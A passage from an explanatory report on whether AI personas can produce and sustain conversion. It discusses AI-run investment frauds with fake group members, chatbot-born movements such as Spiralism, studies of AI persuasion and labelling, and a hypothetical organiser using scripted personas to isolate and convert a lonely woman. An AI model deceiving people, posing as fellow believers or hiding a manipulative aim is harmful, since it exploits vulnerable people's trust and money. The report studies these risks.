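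Check Point found that the members' phone numbers were unreachable internet numbers and their photographs appeared nowhere else online. Their messages were similar in structure, timing and tone. The group always announced its trades after the market had closed, and one trade was at a price the shares had never reached that day. After several weeks, the experts offered access to an exclusive trading app, which Apple and Google had accepted into their app stores. The app asked for identity documents and a deposit, then displayed whatever balance the fraudsters chose.

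Nobody in the group ever disagreed. The reasoning about copied advisers implies that an occasional sceptic would have made the others more believable, and some participants in Lee and Lee's experiment found unanimous agents suspicious. The fraudsters may not have known this, or it may not have mattered to them. A fraudster who can text thousands of people at little cost doesn't need to keep those who find 90 cheerful investors odd, even if most of them leave.

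This evidence has two large gaps. Check Point inferred from the photographs and messages that the fraudsters used language models, but it didn't observe the AI at work. The inference is plausible, though the company sells protection against such frauds. Check Point also calls the campaign successful without saying how many people joined, how many paid or how much they lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* cites an FBI figure of more than $6.5 billion in losses over a year, but this covers all investment fraud. In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused several fake trading platforms and WhatsApp "investment clubs" of taking at least $14 million from investors. Neither figure measures what the fake companions contributed.

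One attentive persona, without a crowd of others, can apparently be enough to get money from some people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian town of Poipet, whose staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages from invented lovers, investment experts and police officers. Some of the staff may themselves have been victims of trafficking. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its members wrote of individuals who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. The report mentions no fake group of fellow investors, and nobody has measured how many more people would pay if 90 other personas were also encouraging them.

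### What a deposit says about belief

Asch's subjects lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so their answers couldn't show whether they believed what they said. A person who sends her savings to a trading platform loses them if the platform is fake. She is unlikely to take that risk just to avoid an awkward moment in a chat group, so her payment is good evidence that the fraud has affected her private judgement.

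It is weaker evidence of firm belief, because the promised profits were so large. Suppose she thinks that she will either receive the promised profit or lose her whole deposit. If she cares only about the average result, paying makes sense whenever

p > 1 / (1 + g)

where p is the probability she gives to the promise and g is the promised profit as a multiple of her deposit. Check Point's fraudsters promised profits of 370 to 700 per cent, so g lies between 3.7 and 7. At the lower figure she needs to think there is a 21 per cent chance that the platform is honest, and at the higher figure only 12.5 per cent. A cautious person would want better odds, but someone could still pay while thinking that the whole thing was probably a fraud. Later deposits are harder to interpret, because by then she has seen false profits on her screen.

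Even a victim who feels certain has only accepted a claim about a company, and hasn't converted. She accepted it because she wants to be better off, which she already wanted before she met the group. She doesn't have to change her idea of a good life, her loyalties or her account of her own past. Unlike her, a convert who gives a tenth of her income to a church generally doesn't expect a financial return.

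The fraud resembles recruitment to a sect in one respect. Check Point thinks that after weeks of friendly attention, leaving felt to victims like walking away from people who had invested time and care in them. If so, some victims had formed an emotional bond with the personas. But this is the company's interpretation, and it doesn't report interviews with victims. The experts' manner, the forged profits, the app's presence in official stores and greed could also explain why people paid.

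### Spiritual movements around chatbots

"Spiralism" is a loose set of beliefs that spread among chatbot users in 2025. Nobody seems to have planted its AI personas. It is named after the spirals that recur in its writings, which also often mention recursion, resonance and awakening. Adele Lopez gave the fullest early description in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a long post on LessWrong that September, based on what users had published on Reddit and elsewhere.

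In the pattern Lopez describes, a person talks at length with one chatbot, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot takes a name and writes as though it has become conscious. The person comes to believe this and sees the two of them as partners with a mission. They then publish manifestos together and share prompts meant to awaken the same kind of persona in other people's chatbots. On forums and chat servers they meet other people doing the same, and some pass messages between their AIs.

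On this account, a user already had a belief and one AI companion, rather than eight personas who all agreed, before she found a human community. The community gave her other people who took both the belief and the companion seriously. This reverses the order in Lofland and Stark's sect, where the group came first and belief followed. It still fits their finding that attachment comes before doctrine, if attachment to a chatbot counts.

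The evidence is informal. Lopez could see only people who posted, so she missed users for whom one AI was enough and who never sought company. Some of the posters may have been playing a game. She found that many posters had a prior interest in mysticism, used drugs heavily or had a history of mental illness, so they may already have been searching. Nobody has followed a sample of them to learn how many still believed a year later.

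The models could have supplied the shared imagery even if the users had not influenced one another. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they usually drifted towards gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language. Thousands of people could therefore receive similar revelations separately, and then take the similarity as confirmation when they met. Martin made much the same mistake in treating the dreams and arrivals of people sent by one research team as confirmation.

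In another case, AI agents appeared to found a religion by themselves. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents to post on while people watched. Within days, agents were writing scripture for "Crustafarianism", a faith based on the way lobsters shed their shells. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent, so some of the supposedly artificial believers may have been human. Crustafarianism amused many people, but there seems to be no reliable account of anyone adopting it as a faith. The case shows how quickly software can produce the outward signs of a congregation, but it is not evidence that those signs convert people.

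### How language models answer a possible convert

Spiralism raises the question of whether chatbots, without being instructed to, recruit people. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 language models respond to someone thinking of changing religion. The simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The test covered 182 possible moves between 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, and produced 3,640 answers.

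One of the 20 models, GPT-5.4, also acted as the judge. It scored every answer, including its own, from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people scored 28 of the answers as a check, and in 88 per cent of comparisons the model's score was within a point of the human consensus. For each religion, Israelsen and colleagues then calculated

directional preference = J − L

where J is the average score when the user wants to join that religion and L is the average when the user wants to leave it. A positive result means that the models are kinder to people on their way in than to people on their way out.

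On average, the models favoured the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. They differed on Buddhism, for example, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided, and for every religion, more than a fifth of its answers were strongly encouraging or discouraging.

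Israelsen and colleagues found no model that actively advocated religious change. The models were responding to an interest the user had already expressed, and they rarely encouraged or discouraged the user directly.

Some of the differences may be reasonable, since religions differ in how readily they accept newcomers and in the consequences of leaving. The study also used single questions with no earlier conversation, while the spiralists had talked to their chatbots for weeks. It included no human participants, so it can't show whether a slightly warmer answer changes what anyone does. But most of these models would mildly encourage someone who is already leaning towards a faith. If she asked several, she might take their answers as separate endorsements, even though each partly repeated her own inclination.

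An organiser who wanted the Tuesday group to convert people would therefore have to instruct the personas to do it. The table compares cases in which people met planted or artificial companions.

| Case | Who was fake | What the real people believed about them | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's flying-saucer group, 1954 | At least eight covert researchers | They were fellow believers, and some were spiritually important | Members took new arrivals as confirmation, and Riecken's behaviour helped to produce the Christmas message | They believed before the researchers came, and Martin already explained away failures |
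| "Truman Show" investment fraud, 2025–26 | Two experts and about 90 group members, probably run with AI | They were real investors making money | Victims handed over deposits and identity documents, in unknown numbers | Forged profits, borrowed brand names, official app stores and the size of the promised return |
| Cambodian scam network, 2026 | Lovers, experts and officials played by staff using ChatGPT | They were who they claimed to be | Some targets reportedly lost thousands of dollars | Romance, fear of the police and urgent deadlines, with no fake peers reported |
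| Spiralism, 2025 | Usually one openly artificial chatbot per person | It had become conscious and shared a mission with them | Some people took on a new cause and looked for others who shared it | Earlier interest in mysticism, drug use, mental illness, role play and later contact with other believers |
| Crustafarianism on Moltbook, 2026 | AI agents, and possibly people posing as agents | Observers disagreed about how far the agents acted alone | No known human conversion | People may have prompted or written the posts |

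## Outside ties, commitment and the discovery that the group is fake

Suppose that after three months in the Tuesday group, the woman says the closing prayer and means it. A year later she may still mean it, or she may have drifted back to her old church without a crisis. She may also have found out who runs the group.

### The people she still talks to

In *The Sacred Canopy*, the sociologist Peter Berger (1967) argued that nobody can sustain a view of the world alone. He thought that people build a shared world by acting and talking, come to experience it as a fact outside themselves, and then absorb it as their own view. It stays real to them because others keep treating it as real. For example, a man who believes in providence hears his wife thank God for a safe journey and his neighbour call an illness a trial. Both make his belief seem obvious without arguing for it. Berger called the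 people and institutions that do this for a belief its plausibility structure. If the man's wife dies or he moves away, the conversation may stop, and he can begin to doubt his belief although nobody has refuted it.

On this view, staying converted is harder than converting. Berger and Thomas Luckmann wrote in 1966 that Saul might have become Paul on his own, but could remain Paul only among Christians who recognised him as Paul.

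Personas can supply this conversation at any hour. If the woman's car breaks down at midnight, one of them can tell her what God meant by it. But her sister, her manager and the mechanic will say that it broke down because it is fourteen years old. The personas can prepare her for such remarks, but they can't remove these people from her life. If they urge her to avoid her family, her family will probably notice, and she may resent the pressure. They could more easily fill her evenings, leaving her less time for other people. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest users socialised less, though they may have been lonelier to begin with.

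Berger may have exaggerated how much agreement a believer needs. He thought that living among people of other faiths and none would weaken religion, but many people in religiously mixed countries remain devout, and the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society notes that he later changed some of his views. Another sociologist, Christian Smith, replied in the 1990s that a modern believer needs only an "umbrella", a small circle of like-minded people, rather than a "canopy" over the whole society. Smith's view is more encouraging for the organiser, because eight personas might be enough to form such a circle.

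Outside ties also affect who joins. In 1980 Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge published figures from a Mormon mission in Washington state. About one attempt in a thousand led to a conversion when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when they first met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Ordinary Mormons received written advice to make friends with people first and bring up their religion later.

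Friendship can't explain the whole difference, since anyone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already. Lewis (2014) shows in *Social Networks and Conversion* that converts to new religions don't always first meet the group through their networks, and that a movement's pattern of recruitment changes over time. Still, Everton reports in *Networks and Religion* that social scientists are reasonably confident that networks help religions keep members as well as recruit them.

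An already isolated person would suit the organiser best, because she has few outside ties to overcome. Galanter found that the workshop guests who eventually joined the Unification Church had weaker outside ties than those who did not. Someone newly widowed, or housebound in a strange town, may hear no other explanation of the car all week, and she has nobody to ask whether the other eight exist. But her isolation can end when she finds a job or a neighbour starts to call. Isolation also limits the group's spread, because a convert with no friends has nobody to bring.

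### What strict rules would do for a synthetic group

Some churches ask their members to give up alcohol, dress oddly or donate a tenth of their income, and many of these churches retain their members well. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, explained how this could be rational. Members of a congregation produce worship together, so each member's enjoyment depends on the effort of the rest. Anyone who comes for the company but barely sings is a free rider who lowers the value of the service for everybody.

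An invented example shows how a pointless burden can help a group's keen members. Five keen members each put 10 units of effort into an evening and five half-hearted members each put in 2, so the average is 6. A keen member's benefit equals the average effort, while a half-hearted member gets three tenths of it, or 1.8. The group then imposes a rule that takes 3 units of benefit from everyone who stays. The half-hearted members leave because they would lose more than they gain. Average effort rises to 10, and each keen member's net benefit rises from 6 to 10 − 3 = 7. The rule also keeps free riders out, because one who came back would gain only 2.6 from the higher average effort and lose 3.

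Rules can also work by making activities outside the group less attractive. A member who can't drink or dance has fewer reasons to spend Saturday elsewhere. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) quotes Iannaccone as saying that such strictness "enables a group to offer more benefits to current and potential members".

Gerald Marwell questioned the theory in 1996, writing that we still didn't know whether strict churches are strong, much less why. Committed people may choose strict rules, which would make the rules a sign of commitment rather than its cause. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, adds that people often contribute more the longer they have been exposed to a religion, so a church that screens out every half-hearted visitor loses some who would have become devout.

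The eight personas in the Tuesday group sing as loudly as the organiser likes, so the organiser doesn't need rules to screen out free riders, which is the main benefit of such rules in Iannaccone's account. The organiser could still use rules to keep the woman away from other company or to find out whether she is serious. But the organiser has little reason to hurry, since personas don't tire of a visitor who contributes nothing. A synthetic group can follow McBride's advice much more easily than a real one and let her free-ride for years.

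The group could ask her to make real sacrifices, such as fasting, giving money or no longer seeing her friends, although it couldn't check whether she had fasted. Real benefits would be harder to provide. Members of a strict church look after one another's children, lend money, find one another jobs and bring food after an operation. Personas can offer advice and attention, but she could get both from an ordinary companion app that doesn't ask her to give anything up. An organiser who wants her to make large sacrifices would need to offer something she can't get elsewhere with fewer demands, such as the doctrine itself, practical help from paid staff, or other human members.

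### How long a changed mind stays changed

*Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014) measured how long simple agreement with a group lasts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated 280 photographs of women's faces on an eight-point scale, and after each rating saw the supposed average rating from 200 other students. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. Their ratings were still closer to the group's for up to three days, but not afterwards.

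The effect outlasted the session, so the students were doing more than complying to avoid embarrassment. But they had only seen a number, with no reason given for finding a face attractive, and they had little cause to think about it again. If the woman's agreement faded at the same rate, it would be gone by Friday, and the organiser would need the personas to write to her during the week.

Conversations with AI usually have effects that last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who discussed a political issue with GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change a month later. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose AI beat debate champions. They went back to 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their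 conversations.

Other studies have tested whether chatbots can change people's values and habits of thought. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts. In a 400-person trial reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), talking to an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The table compares the initial and later effects. Brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals where they help show whether an effect lasted.

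| Who tried to change what | Time to follow-up | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, political attitudes (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders, political attitudes (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI, towards stricter moral judgements (Teng and colleagues) | 14–16 days | 1.25 points on a 9-point scale | 1.48 points |
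| AI, towards more lenient moral judgements (Teng and colleagues) | 14–16 days | 0.50 points on a 9-point scale | 0.67 points |
| AI, intellectual humility | 14 days | 0.19 scale points | 0.19 scale points |

The political results suggest that change fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people kept about 39 per cent of an effect each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies. The remaining effect was also small, and in a separate experiment on charitable giving, the same researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

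Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, because their participants' judgements held for two weeks, while conformity in judging faces disappeared after three days in another experiment. But the two experiments differed in almost every respect, including whether anyone offered an argument. Teng and colleagues' chatbot also argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle would look like lasting persuasion in both directions. They report that further analyses ruled this out. However, the ratings in their control condition started near the middle of the scale, so the stability of those ratings is little evidence of how extreme ones would behave.

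*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports changes that lasted two weeks. The effect of one model's arguments for following moral rules partly faded, while the effect of another's arguments for judging acts by their consequences did not detectably fade.

All these people could change an answer without changing how they lived, and most had only one or two short conversations with a single AI. The woman, however, hears the same doctrine every week from characters she knows. Repetition might sustain a change that would otherwise fade, as Berger would expect, but no published study has followed people in a group of personas for months.

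### What an AI label does

If the woman has always known that her companions are software, she has less to discover. Some lawmakers hope this knowledge protects people, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell users when they are talking to an AI.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting a little-known policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The effect was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label. The 95 per cent interval ran from 2.9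 points smaller to 0.8 points larger, which rules out a large reduction but not a small one.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of an AI label by having a chatbot argue for a policy in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying they were dealing with AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Unlike the instructions, the label gave people little new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

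An honest notice on the Tuesday group might therefore need to say that the organiser has instructed all eight members to convert the reader. Even that could leave half the effect, and she might get used to it by the third week. Both experiments also used arguments full of facts, which people can assess whoever makes them. Gallegos and colleagues expected that a label would reduce persuasion more if AI messages became personal and human-sounding. Much of what the personas offer is personal, such as Daniel's story about leaving the casino, which is only evidence if Daniel exists.

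### Finding out later

A woman who discovered that her friends in the group were AI personas would learn much more than a label could tell her. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed that a belief can survive the discovery that the evidence for it was false. They gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates a task, such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then false reports of how well they had done. The researchers later explained that they had fixed the reports in advance. Participants accepted this, but many went on judging their own ability by the false reports. Onlookers who had overheard the explanation also went on judging the participants by those reports.

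A common interpretation is that people who hear they have done well think of reasons for it, and keep those reasons after they learn the praise was fake. Suppose the personas have told the woman that she has a gift for understanding scripture, and she remembers that she was always a careful reader and that her grandmother said so too. If she learns that an organiser wrote the compliment, she still has those memories as reasons to believe it.

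Ross and colleagues also found that participants' false beliefs about themselves generally disappeared when the researchers explained how such impressions persist after their evidence is discredited. Later research is more encouraging about corrections. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 per cent of participants believed in an event that had never happened to them. That share fell to 6.8 per cent after the researchers explained the deception, and was 8 per cent among those who answered three days later. In *Debriefing works*, people found fake news stories less believable a week after a detailed correction, and most of those who still "remembered" a story no longer believed it.

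AI can create a false belief and then remove it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. Some participants may have overstated how much their belief fell because they now knew what the researchers thought. The researchers also measured belief straight after the correction.

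In these studies, the researchers corrected the belief itself. The woman learns that the personas' lives were invented and their agreement scripted, but nobody has shown her that the doctrine is false. The beliefs in the studies were also new, whereas she may have spent a year praying, giving up friends and explaining herself to her sister.

Her trust in the speakers is more likely to suffer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them were shown its manipulative tactics and aims on screen during the conversation. They moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than the others, and thought it less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. People may also distrust those responsible. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who read the chatbot's instructions found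 the campaign behind it less acceptable and wanted harsher penalties for it.

Those people learned of the manipulation while it was happening and had no friendship to lose. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted generative AI more after it misled them, before they received the correction. If the woman's trust has grown in the same way for a year, losing it could be much more painful, and she might also come to distrust the doctrine, real churches, or anyone she meets online.

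### Losing the friends and losing the faith

The woman could lose the companions without learning anything about them. The organiser might run out of money, or a new model might change how all eight personas behave. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users mourned as though somebody had died, although they had known they were using software. The closure gave them no reason to think anything their companions had said was false. If the woman lost the Tuesday group, the doctrine would be as well supported as before, but she would have nobody to discuss it with. Berger's theory predicts that it would slowly seem less real to her.

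She could also discover that the personas are fake while they are still active. She might decide that they have been kind to her anyway, and keep coming back without believing what they teach. Or she might leave them and keep the faith, especially if she has found arguments she can check or habits that have improved her life. She might even decide that God used a dishonest organiser to reach her. After the 1954 prophecy failed, Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from space. A believer who leaves the personas would be most likely to keep her faith if she could practise it elsewhere, such as in an existing church with similar teaching.

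### When real people join

The organiser could prepare for this by recruiting other human members. Eight personas would make the group look lively, a few people would stay, and the personas would introduce them to one another. As real friendships formed, the personas could leave, with Ruth moving abroad and Daniel becoming too busy to attend, until all the members were real.

An organiser might have to recruit many people to gain eight lasting members. If personas kept one willing participant in twenty-five, as the Unification Church did after two years, the organiser would need 200 willing participants. If the personas did only as well as missionaries knocking on strangers' doors, they would have to approach about 8,000 people. The human members could then invite their own friends and relatives, which the personas could not do.

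A laboratory experiment suggests that the planted members' influence could continue after they leave. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked small groups in a dark room to estimate how far a stationary point of light had moved. The light appeared to move, and people judging alone usually said it had moved about four inches. Confederates planted in the groups said about 15 inches. The researchers then replaced one member at a time with a newcomer until all the confederates had gone. The estimates remained exaggerated for four or five more replacements, but they gradually shrank until people answered much as they would have alone.

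Nobody in that experiment cared how far the light had moved. A doctrine with texts, rituals and friendships behind it might last longer, or it might collapse sooner once members compared their experiences. Chen and colleagues' mixed groups don't settle this, because the agents stayed to the end. Players who used the agents' wording without much liking it might have dropped it if the agents had left.

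Reddit is a well-known example of a real community that began with fake members. Its co-founder Steve Huffman has said that when the site opened in 2005, he and Alexis Ohanian posted most of the links under invented usernames. An extra box on their submission page let them make up a new user for each link. They wanted to make the site look busy and to set its tone by posting what they would like to read. Within months, enough real users were posting that the founders could stop.

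This shows that fake members can help a site through the period when nobody wants to be first, but not that they can make anyone believe something. Visitors came for links, and an article was just as interesting whoever had posted it. They didn't have to trust the invented users, befriend them or live as they did. The story also comes from the founders of a site that succeeded, and there was no comparison to show whether Reddit would have grown without the fake accounts.

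In a religious group, the planted members would have influenced what people believed as well as filling an empty page. If the woman discovers that they are fake after seven other real people have joined, she can keep those friends, whose affection and sacrifices are real, and they can help her go on believing. But if the same eight personas persuaded them all, their agreement adds very little evidence that the doctrine is true.
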